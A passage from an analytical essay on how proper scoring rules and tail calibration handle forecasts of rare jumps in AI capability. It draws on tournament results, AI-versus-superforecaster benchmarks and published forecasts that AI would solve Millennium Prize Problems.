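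With L = 0.001, the penalty for adding a false scenario is at most 0.001001 × D, and the penalty for omitting a real one is at most 0.001 × D. The actual penalties can be much smaller. Suppose next year's longest time horizon will be either 50 hours or 1,000 hours. G assigns 1,000 hours a probability of one in a million, F assigns it 100%, and M about 0.1%.

| Score | D | Upper bound for either mistake | Actual cost of adding a false scenario | Actual cost of omitting a real one |
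|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| CRPS | 950 hours | 57 minutes | 3.4 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Log | 13.8 | 0.014 | 0.0010 | 0.0059 |

For the Brier score and the CRPS, the expected loss depends on the squared gap between the forecast and the truth. The gap between M and G is L times the gap between F and G, so both mistakes add exactly L² × D to the expected loss, or a millionth of D. Under the log score, the expected penalty for omitting a real scenario is about six times the penalty for adding a false one. Even so, with one outcome a year, it would take about 1,600 years to have an 80% chance of seeing the 1,000-hour outcome that reveals the omission.

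### Tail properties that cannot be elicited

An evaluator might instead ask forecasters for a single number that describes the tail, and score that. Statisticians call a property of a distribution "elicitable" if some score has its highest expected value only when the forecaster reports the property's true value. The mean is elicitable with the negative squared error as the score, and the median with the negative absolute error. Waghmare and Ziegel also list the other quantiles as elicitable, such as the level a quantity has a 1% chance of exceeding.

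The upper endpoint is not elicitable. Suppose that in one scenario the time horizon cannot go above 100 hours, and in another it can reach 1,000. A forecaster who gives the second scenario any weight at all must believe in an upper endpoint of 1,000 hours. Now take a score that rewards the correct endpoint in each scenario. Reporting 100 beats reporting 1,000 by an average of a points in the first scenario, and loses by an average of b points in the second. If the second scenario has weight λ, reporting 1,000 gains

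λb − (1 − λ)a

This is negative whenever λ is below a/(a + b). If a and b are equal, the cutoff is 1/2, so a forecaster who gives the 1,000-hour scenario a 10% chance does better by reporting 100, which they believe to be false. An evaluator can lower the cutoff by raising b, but not to zero.

The same argument shows that the tail index, which measures how slowly the probability of extreme values declines, is not elicitable. In a heavy-tailed distribution with tail index γ, the chance of exceeding x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−1/γ). Raising the threshold tenfold cuts the chance by a factor of ten if γ is 1 and a hundred if γ is 0.5. A mixture of two such distributions has the larger of their two γ values, however little weight the distribution with that value has. Brehmer and Strokorb show that even a label with finitely many values, such as "heavy-tailed" or "not heavy-tailed", is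 not elicitable.

Some properties that are not elicitable on their own can be calculated from several reported numbers. The variance, for example, can be calculated from the mean and the average square. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under mild conditions, no finite list of well-behaved numbers does the same for the upper endpoint or the tail index. A forecast of the whole distribution specifies both, and under a strictly proper score the true distribution is the only report with the best expected score. But the theorem also covers these properties, so a forecast with a very different tail index can come arbitrarily close to that score. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) accordingly warns that small differences in expected scores need not mean that two forecasts have similar tails.

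Using many proper scores at once doesn't solve the problem either. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, consider a collection of scores in which at least one always penalises a heavier tail by some minimum amount. They prove that the loss from forecasting G has no upper limit across the collection whenever the true distribution has a heavier tail than G, even if the two differ only slightly. Such a collection could tell a right tail from a wrong one, but it could not rank two forecasters who are both wrong, which evaluators usually need to do.

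### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns behaviour at the far end of a distribution, while most questions about AI have a finite threshold. The Brier score elicits, for example, the probability that the time horizon will pass 100 hours by a given date. If the true probability is 2%, a forecast of 0.1% has an expected score 0.00036 worse than a forecast of 2%, and no mixing can reduce that gap. At any fixed threshold, the mixture M in the proof differs from G by at most L, so its expected score is close to the best possible partly because its probabilities are close to G's. For a question like this, forecasters are hard to rank because there are too few events. Brehmer and Strokorb note that high quantiles are easier to assess than the tail index.

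On a yes-or-no question, the theorem applies only to the difference between an impossible event and a possible one. If a jump is impossible, a forecast of 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by a millionth of a point, and a forecast of 0.01% worsens it by a hundredth of that. No proper score with finite expected values can separate an impossible event from every barely possible one by a fixed margin.

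In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) scored probability forecasts for weather more extreme than any in the local record. They set thresholds at and beyond the most extreme temperatures and wind speeds for each place and calendar month from 1979 to 2021. They then used the Brier score and the threshold-weighted CRPS to compare four AI systems with a leading physics-based system on every eligible case in 2022, whether or not a record was broken. The AI systems scored better for heat and cold at almost every threshold and lead time. For heat, their advantage grew as the threshold rose further above the record, partly because the physics-based system assigned too much probability to such events.

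This comparison was possible because many places broke their records in 2022, so the researchers had outcomes on both sides of the thresholds. However, some of the AI systems' improvements came mainly from cases where the threshold was not passed, and in those cases a forecaster can gain simply by giving extremes less probability. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that rankings of single-valued forecasts for 2020 could reverse when they changed only the dataset used as the truth. Rankings of AI time horizon forecasts could have the same problem, because time horizon measurements have a wide range of error.

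The assumption of finite expected scores matters for the log score. If G gives no probability to something that can happen under F, then D is infinite and neither bound is useful. M gives every outcome at least 1 − L times the probability that G gives it, so adding a false scenario lowers the log score by at most −ln(1 − L) whatever the outcome, or about 0.001 per question when L = 0.001. Omitting a real scenario, however, lowers the expected log score by an infinite amount. The log score therefore separates a forecaster who rules out a possible jump from one who gives it 0.1%, but only in expectation.

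Two different forecasts that already exist have a fixed gap in expected score, and under a strictly proper score enough outcomes will reveal it, however small it is. In the theorem, by contrast, one first chooses how small the gap should be and then constructs a forecast to fit.

Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, argue that the theorem is no special reason to avoid scores for extremes, because the same construction works for an ordinary property like the variance. For example, a forecaster could start with a forecast that puts all its probability on one time horizon, then move a probability of 1/d to a horizon d hours longer. If the original forecast was right, this worsens the expected CRPS by about 1/d hours but raises the variance by about d. A large enough d therefore makes the variance enormous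 while barely changing the expected score.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues conclude that a score can test only the parts of a distribution that the data cover. With n outcomes, no method can reliably tell G from M if n × L is small. At L = 0.001, a hundred yearly outcomes have a 90% chance of including nothing from the jump scenario. Any claim about the tail then depends on a mathematical assumption that connects it to the data. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and other rare large values, provides such an assumption for yearly rainfall maxima. The assumption is much harder to defend for a first AI jump, which could come from a process that played no part in earlier progress.

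### Scoring only the largest observations

*Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* tries to get around the theorem by changing what is scored. An evaluator divides each of the k largest observations by the (k+1)th largest, then scores the ratios against the tail implied by each forecaster's distribution. As the sample grows, the (k+1)th largest observation moves further into the tail, where the tail index determines how the ratios are distributed.

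The method assumes a heavy tail, and its theory assumes that all observations are independent draws from the same distribution. It also needs a lot of data. Simulations with a true tail index of 1 used the log score to select among 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. With 1,000 observations, this did not reliably give the right value. With 100,000, it did so in all 100 simulations for one type of distribution, but for another only when the evaluator used a small enough share of the largest values.

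On 1,340 real car-injury claims, the method could not distinguish a tail index of 0.8 from one of 1. If two distributions with these indices give the same probability of exceeding one high threshold, their probabilities of exceeding a threshold a hundred times higher differ by a factor of about three. AI time horizons would be even harder to analyse, because they rise from one generation of models to the next and a yearly maximum adds only one observation a year.

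### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking whether each forecaster's probabilities for extreme values match what happens, without combining the results into a score. They choose a high threshold t and first ask whether outcomes exceed it as often as predicted:

occurrence ratio = number of outcomes above t / sum of the stated probabilities of exceeding t

A ratio above 1 means that the forecaster gave extremes too little probability. The other check concerns how far outcomes go beyond the threshold. For each outcome y above t, Allen and colleagues calculate

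z = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

For a result y above a threshold t, let z be the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of at most y, assuming that it would exceed t. If these conditional forecasts are right, the values of z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster is tail calibrated if the forecasts pass both this check and a check on the number of results above t, as t rises towards the upper endpoint. Both checks are necessary because a forecaster can predict the right number of extremes but the wrong sizes, or the right sizes but a hundred times too many extremes.

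The researchers tested this on 81,548 pairs of rainfall forecasts and measurements from 112 European weather stations. They corrected the raw forecasts once with a logistic distribution and once with a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail. The logistic version's average CRPS was about 1% better, but its tail was much too light, and it failed both checks at thresholds of 10 and 15 millimetres.

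Allen and colleagues describe the extreme value version as tail calibrated, but their test results are mixed. At the 5% significance level, it failed one of the two checks at each of the three thresholds they tried: the size check at 5 and 10 millimetres, and the frequency check at 15. The tests are probably too strict because they treat all measurements as independent, while rain often falls on neighbouring stations at the same time. The extreme value version's heavier tail was still clearly better, but the CRPS ranked that version second.

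Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration doesn't show which forecaster knows more. Allen and colleagues suggest grouping forecasts by the information available when they were made, and preferring forecasters who remain calibrated within finer groups. They acknowledge that this gives no ranking when forecasters are miscalibrated, or when each is calibrated on information the other lacks.

Both checks also need outcomes above the threshold. At 15 millimetres, about one measurement in 200 exceeded it, leaving roughly 400. After five years without an AI jump there are no such outcomes, so nobody can calculate any value of z. The forecaster who said 0.1% a year expected 0.005 jumps and the one who said 20% expected one, but both have an occurrence ratio of zero. The gap between expected and observed jumps counts against the higher forecast, but an ordinary score already uses that evidence.

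### Tail-scale invariant scores

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues address a different problem, which arises when an evaluator averages scores over quantities of different sizes. Under the CRPS, the penalty for a spread that is 50% too wide is ten times as large when the true spread is 100 hours as when it is 10 hours. An average over many AI forecasts would therefore depend mostly on the questions with the largest numbers.

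A score is locally scale invariant if a small error, measured as a share of the true spread, costs the same at every scale. It is locally *tail*-scale invariant if this holds for the part of the distribution above a high threshold. The censored likelihood score already has this property, but it needs a probability density, which complicated forecasting models may not provide. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues therefore study a scaled version of the threshold-weighted CRPS. Let X and X′ be independent draws from the forecast, and let d(a, b) be the distance between two values after raising any value below t to t. The score is

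−E[d(X, y)] / E[d(X, X′)] − ½ ln E[d(X, X′)]

where E is the average over the forecast. Dividing by the forecast's own spread removes the dependence on scale, and the logarithm stops forecasters from gaining by making that spread too wide.

One test compared the ordinary weighted CRPS with a scaled version on simulated water levels, based on yearly maxima in the Great Lakes since 1918. The spread was more than twice as large for Lake Michigan-Huron as for Lake Superior. One model had the right spread for Michigan-Huron but one 50% too wide for Superior, and the other had the right spread for Superior but one 50% too wide for Michigan-Huron. A fair score would rank each model first about half the time. The ordinary weighted CRPS strongly favoured the model that was right about the larger spread, while the scaled version came much closer to an even split.

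The theorem also applies to the scaled score, because that score is proper. To use its advantage, an evaluator needs forecasts of several quantities with different spreads, and enough outcomes above each threshold to show which forecaster's tail is right. The rainfall analysis in the same paper draws on a network of 685 stations and uses only those with at least 60 years of measurements.

Scaling can make the problem worse when no outcome has passed the threshold. Suppose two forecasters agree on the exact time horizon that an AI jump would produce, but one gives the jump a probability of 0.1% and the other 20%. By the formula above, a year without a jump puts the 0.1% forecaster 2.7 points ahead, and a jump would put that forecaster about 495 points behind. The reward for a year without a jump grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero, and at exactly zero the formula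 is undefined because the forecast has no spread above the threshold. After one year without a jump, a forecast of one in a million leads a forecast of 0.1% by 3.5 points, compared with 0.001 under the log score.

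## Whether accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to extreme ones

Nobody can score a forecast of a jump in AI capabilities that hasn't happened, but many of the people who make such forecasts also have records on elections, interest rates or car sales. Ranking them by those records assumes that forecasting skill is a stable trait, that it shows on the questions that resolve, and that the same skill determines how well people forecast extreme events.

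### What each premise needs

To show that skill is stable, researchers have to score the same people on two separate sets of questions. Somebody always finishes in the top 2% on the first set, but if scores were pure luck, only 2% of those people would finish there again on the second. The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a four-year forecasting contest that began in 2011. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), its superforecasters consistently outperformed the other volunteers.

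Even when forecasters have real skill, it looks larger in the period used to select them. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% of forecasters score on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If scores in two periods have a correlation of 0.5, the same people will average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in the second period, which is around the top 11%.

Resolved questions can reveal skill only if there are enough of them and they demand the same abilities as the questions people care about. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that the abilities are the same, which is that tournament organisers have to write narrow, clear-cut questions and real problems are messier. Tournaments also leave out questions that take too long to resolve, so someone who is good at spotting changes that take ten years to build up gets no credit for it in a three-year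 contest.

The link to extreme events is the hardest to establish because it requires forecasters with scores on both ordinary and extreme questions, and no forecaster has a score on AI jumps yet. In other fields, forecasts can be accurate on ordinary questions and poor on extreme ones. In the rainfall study by Allen and colleagues, the method with the slightly better average score was far worse at forecasting the tail. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described existential risk as a field with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". A few months later, a large tournament began to collect data on the problem.

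### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts in one of these fields. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first forecast alone, then debated in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then debated again after the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For outcomes that nobody will know for decades, the organisers also tested how well participants predicted other people's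 forecasts.

The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at around the 3rd percentile.

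But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

The organisers say the rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen, and others were about quantities that move slowly. A no-change rule can never predict a jump, and neither can a trend rule, since a jump is by definition far above the trend. Yet on these 38 questions such a rule was at least as accurate as a typical superforecaster, which is a serious problem for using ordinary accuracy to judge forecasts of a jump.

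### What one gold medal does to the scores

Everyone did badly on the AI questions, and the superforecasters did worse than the others. Three of the questions were about language models' scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (an exam in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Another was about the year in which an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025.

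| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The Olympiad forecast can be scored as a yes-or-no question about whether an AI would reach gold by 2025. The log scores are then ln 0.023 = −3.77 for the superforecasters and ln 0.086 = −2.45 for the experts, so the experts score 1.32 higher. If no AI had reached gold by then, the scores would have been −0.02 and −0.09, and the superforecasters would have scored 0.07 higher. They would need about twenty questions with similar forecasts and a "no" outcome to offset the experts' lead on this one. Averaged over all 38 resolved questions, that lead is 0.035 per question.

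The corresponding likelihood ratio is 3.7, so an observer who began with even odds between the two groups would now be 79% confident in the experts' figure. The scores also measure only the groups' combined forecasts, and individual members may have done much better or worse.

The organisers wrote the question in 2022, so it avoids the main fault of lists that admirers draw up after the event. However, the original question asked for a year, and "by 2025" looks like a natural cutoff only because the medal came in 2025. A log score for the whole forecast would use the probability that each group gave to 2025 specifically.

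The other three AI results support the same conclusion, but they probably share a cause. Suppose each percentage is the chance a group gave to a result at least as high, or as early, as the actual one. A well-calibrated forecaster's percentages would average 50% in the long run. If the four questions were independent, an average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% would arise by chance about once in a thousand times, and one as low as the experts' 24.6% about once in twenty-five. If all four depended entirely on how fast language models improved, the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The superforecasters' numbers were too low under either assumption, but how much this counts against them depends on how correlated the questions were, which nobody has measured.

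On climate technology, the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, so they were more accurate only where progress was slow. Half a dozen questions can't settle whether they were more skilled, but a general expectation of slow change would explain this pattern as well as a difference in skill would. Forecasters with that expectation would do well in most years but badly in the year of a jump.

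### What a correlation near zero can show

The organisers also checked whether participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions was correlated with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

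There may be no link, or the 38 questions may measure skill too poorly to reveal one. Suppose that skill varies between participants with standard deviation s, and that luck on a single question has standard deviation e. Over k independent questions, the share of the variation in average scores that reflects skill is

reliability = s² / (s² + e²/k)

Even if the risk estimates contain no random error at all, luck in the accuracy scores shrinks the correlation:

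observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The table assumes a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates.

| Luck on one question, compared with skill | Reliability over 38 questions | Correlation to expect | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
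| 5 times as large | 60% | 0.23 | 86% |
| 10 times as large | 28% | 0.16 | 53% |
| 20 times as large | 9% | 0.09 | 21% |

A result near zero would be good evidence against a link of this size in the top row, but in the bottom row it would be the usual result even though the link exists. Shared causes lower the reliability further. If luck on any two questions has a correlation of 0.1, the 38 questions carry about as much information as eight independent ones, and the reliability in the middle row drops from 28% to about 7%.

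Which row applies depends on how much the participants differ in skill. The tournament could detect large differences, since the public scored much lower. But its participants were already selected for ability, so the remaining differences between them were probably small. Differences were small in a spring 2026 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, where ten professional forecasters answered up to 99 questions each, more than twice as many as have resolved in the tournament. Their average scores ran from 18.6 to 25.3, and the 95% confidence intervals of all ten overlapped. If the tournament's participants were as similar in skill as these professionals, 38 questions would hardly be enough to rank them correctly.

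The mix of questions may also have hidden a link between accuracy and forecasts of human extinction. People who give low probabilities to everything scored better on the unlikely events that didn't happen, and probably also give low probabilities to extinction. People who expected rapid AI progress scored better on the AI questions and may be more worried about AI. These effects push the correlation in opposite directions and could roughly cancel, in which case a correlation near zero would be weak evidence about skill.

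Even a perfect measure of accuracy would not have shown whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to extreme ones, because the organisers compared accuracy with the *level* of people's risk estimates. Suppose the true risk is 1%, the best forecasters all say 1%, and half of the others say 0.1% and half say 10%. The poor forecasters' estimates are balanced around the right answer on a logarithmic scale, so the correlation is zero, even though ordinary skill carries over perfectly. One could instead check whether the most accurate participants' estimates are closer together, but they could agree and still all be wrong.

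The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09. A "no" would therefore not offset the evidence from the Olympiad medal, which favoured the experts.

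### Whether "1%" means 1%

An evaluator could also use ordinary questions to measure accuracy on unlikely events alone. This would mean collecting such events from as many fields as possible and checking whether those that a forecaster put at 1% happen 1% of the time.

Pooling low-probability forecasts on different subjects makes it practical to collect enough of them to test a forecaster's accuracy. A forecaster who gives 1% to each of 300 independent events should see about three of them happen. Seven or more will happen only about 3% of the time if the true rate is 1%, but about 80% of the time if it is 3%. The same number of questions can test whether events that a forecaster puts at 0.1% really happen 1% of the time, because two or more occurrences would be enough to raise suspicion. Someone who forecasts AI jumps once a year would need 300 years to collect that many answers, but 300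 is an ordinary number on a busy forecasting platform.

In *The knowability of the future* (PNAS, 2026), Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University tested the calibration of 1,014,122 forecasts from three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold) and from Metaculus. The forecasts covered twelve fields and ten years. Overall, events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), this was already true a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when most of the relevant information had yet to appear. Later forecasts were more accurate mainly because they better separated events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

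The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, comments that one can't beat that. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects, much as Paleka and colleagues do with their papal election, that good calibration need not reflect much knowledge, and prefers to split the Brier score into parts. Put all forecasts with the same probability p into a group, let o be the share of that group's events that happened, and let b be the share of all events that happened. Then

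Brier score = −average of (p − o)² + average of (o − b)² − b(1 − b)

The first part of the Brier score penalizes poor calibration, the second rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones, and the third depends only on how common the events are. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 unlikely events happen. One forecaster gives every event a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to 91 of them, of which nine happen, and 0.1% to the other 909, of which one happens. Both are almost perfectly calibrated, but the second forecaster knows much more about which events to worry about. Their Brier scores are about −0.0099 and −0.0091, so even this large advantage makes only a small difference to the score.

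A million forecasts also don't guarantee that the low ones are right. If events given a 1% chance happen 3% of the time, the forecasts are wrong by a factor of three, but on a chart that runs from 0 to 100% they lie almost on the diagonal, where forecasts match outcomes. *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?*, a blogger's analysis of Metaculus forecasts, suggests that the community gave very unlikely events too high a probability. But its lowest group runs from 0 to 5%, so it mixes forecasts of 0.1% with forecasts of 4%. Suppose an evaluator instead had 10,000 separate forecasts of 1%. If the forecasts were right, about 100 of the events should happen, and if the events were independent, the evaluator would know the true rate to within about 0.2 percentage points.

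The greater difficulty is that forecasting errors differ by field. NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms in the PNAS study overestimated the probability of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events in elections. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in a pool. If 5,000 election events and 5,000 technology events all have a forecast of 1%, and 1.5% of the former and 0.5% of the latter happen, the pool looks perfectly calibrated even though the forecasts were too low for elections and too high for technology. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and also found errors specific to each field. These errors changed with the time left until the event, so even a correction for the right field may be wrong for a distant date.

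An evaluator can't reliably correct a forecast of an AI jump by using the error for technology in general, because the direction of the error varies between technologies. The platforms overestimated technological events, so the correction would lower the forecast. But participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated AI progress, and lowering their forecasts would have made them worse. The same participants overestimated progress in hydrogen and carbon capture. To correct in the right direction, the evaluator would have to know whether a jump in AI is more like an AI winning an Olympiad medal or more like hydrogen becoming cheap, which can't be learned from the pooled technology questions.

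An evaluator could test directly whether accuracy carries over from ordinary questions to extreme ones by pooling forecasts about elections, wars and financial markets. The evaluator would pick out the events that most forecasters put below 2%, without using the outcomes, and compare each person's log score on those events with their score on everything else. If people who did well on the ordinary questions also did well on the unlikely ones, it would be more reasonable to expect the same for AI. Otherwise, there would be little reason to rank jump forecasters by their general record.

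### AI systems as forecasters

Few people answer enough questions about unlikely events to test whether their accuracy on ordinary questions carries over. An AI system can answer thousands, and by 2026 the best systems were nearly as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Cassi AI's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from forecasting platforms. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* compare a team of ten AI systems with a team of ten professionals. The AI team trailed by an average of 20.0 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, and by 1.25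 points in spring 2026. The professionals were ahead on 64% of the questions, but many of the AI team's wins were larger. The 95% confidence interval for the AI team's average margin runs from −4.9 to 2.4 points. By the sample-size formula used earlier, an 80% chance of confirming a 1.25-point lead would require about 1,300 questions, not 99.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, including first.

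Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from July 2024, and most came from individuals who worked alone and rarely updated. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that its extrapolation from these forecasts becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also suspects that the systems copy market prices. In an earlier test by the Institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

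*The Copier Line* checked 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market on a harder set of questions. Combining the system's forecasts with the market's beat the market alone, so the system added some information that the market price lacked.

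Copying a prediction market's price does little harm when the price is accurate. But a system that copies a crowd's forecast of an AI jump also copies the crowd's mistakes, and both superforecasters and experts have made large mistakes about AI progress. A high score on ordinary questions wouldn't reveal this weakness.

The instructions that such systems receive may create a similar problem. Metaculus prompts its own AI forecasters to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world changes slowly most of the time. This is good advice for questions about next quarter's car deliveries, and the tournament's no-change rule shows how well it can work. But it also lowers the probability they give to a jump, for a reason unrelated to AI. If every system has the same prompt, a ranking based on ordinary questions can't show whether the advice is wrong for jumps.

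A researcher can run the same AI system on the same unlikely questions with and without the advice about the status quo and compare the log scores, which can't be done with human forecasters. With enough unlikely events from fields that sometimes change abruptly, this would show how much a habit that helps on ordinary questions hurts accuracy on extreme ones. The forecasts that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem could be one such case, but only for systems that had not learned the outcome in training.

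## Forecasts that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for solving each. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. AI systems then helped solve two more within eleven weeks. Researchers, superforecasters and users of forecasting websites had for years estimated the probability of such an event, and most of their estimates were low.

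On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits the proof to 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), came with a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof checkers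 accepted it.

### Who forecast what

The oldest of these forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and collected about 250 estimates of when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, had the latest median, at 27 years, compared with 17 years for wiring a new house and 22 years for proving theorems good enough for a top journal. According to Todd, a similar survey in December 2024 gave a later date, about 2054.

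Around the same time, Metaculus users were answering a narrower question by clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, with a deadline of July 2025. The 73 forecasters gave a median probability of 1% and a mean of 2.8%.

The most carefully designed forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Panelists see background data and each question's resolution rules before they answer, and they give written reasons for their forecasts. Their pay depends partly on proper scores. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median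 superforecaster spent 90.

LEAP asked forecasters for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports medians for 2030 of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, who also helped write the LEAP paper, gave 2%, 40% and 80% for the three dates.

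| Forecasters | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | A leading lab could solve such problems within a year if it chose to | Median of 27 years |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem, like a Millennium Prize Problem | Median of about 2054 |
| Metaculus users, about November 2024 | An AI system solves one before July 2025 | 1% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves one or substantially assists by 2030 | 20.4% |
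| LEAP superforecasters, 2025 | The same | 20.5% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | The same by 2040 | 60% |
| Todd | AI solves one by December 2027 | 7% |
| Leading human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | AI solves one in 2026 | 5% |

The last figure comes from Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

A few people predicted the event without giving a probability, so their predictions cannot receive a Brier or log score. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems, and press reports later suggested that it was Navier-Stokes. He was nearly right about the date, though another company produced the proof. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with a prediction in July 2025 that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

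### From quiet windows to a solution

No AI system solved a Millennium Prize Problem before July 2025, so the Metaculus question resolved "no". A forecast of 1% received a log score of −0.010, and a forecast of 2.8% received −0.028.

Suppose a cautious forecaster said 1% on that question and 5% for 2026, while a bolder one said 5% and 20%. When the Metaculus question closed without a solution, the cautious forecaster led by 0.041 under the log score. The Navier-Stokes proof then gave the bolder forecaster 1.386 points more than the cautious one, which is about what the cautious forecaster would gain over 34 periods without a solution. Under the Brier score, the cautious forecaster gained 0.0024 from the first question and the bolder one gained 0.2625 from the proof, so offsetting the proof would take about 110 such periods. The two outcomes together are 3.8 times more probable under the bolder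 forecasts.

The published forecasts receive the following scores if the September proof counts as a "yes" for every deadline from the end of 2026 onwards.

| Forecast | Log score if AI had solved none | Log score after the proof | Brier score after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for 2026 | −0.05 | −3.00 | −0.90 |
| 7% by December 2027 | −0.07 | −2.66 | −0.86 |
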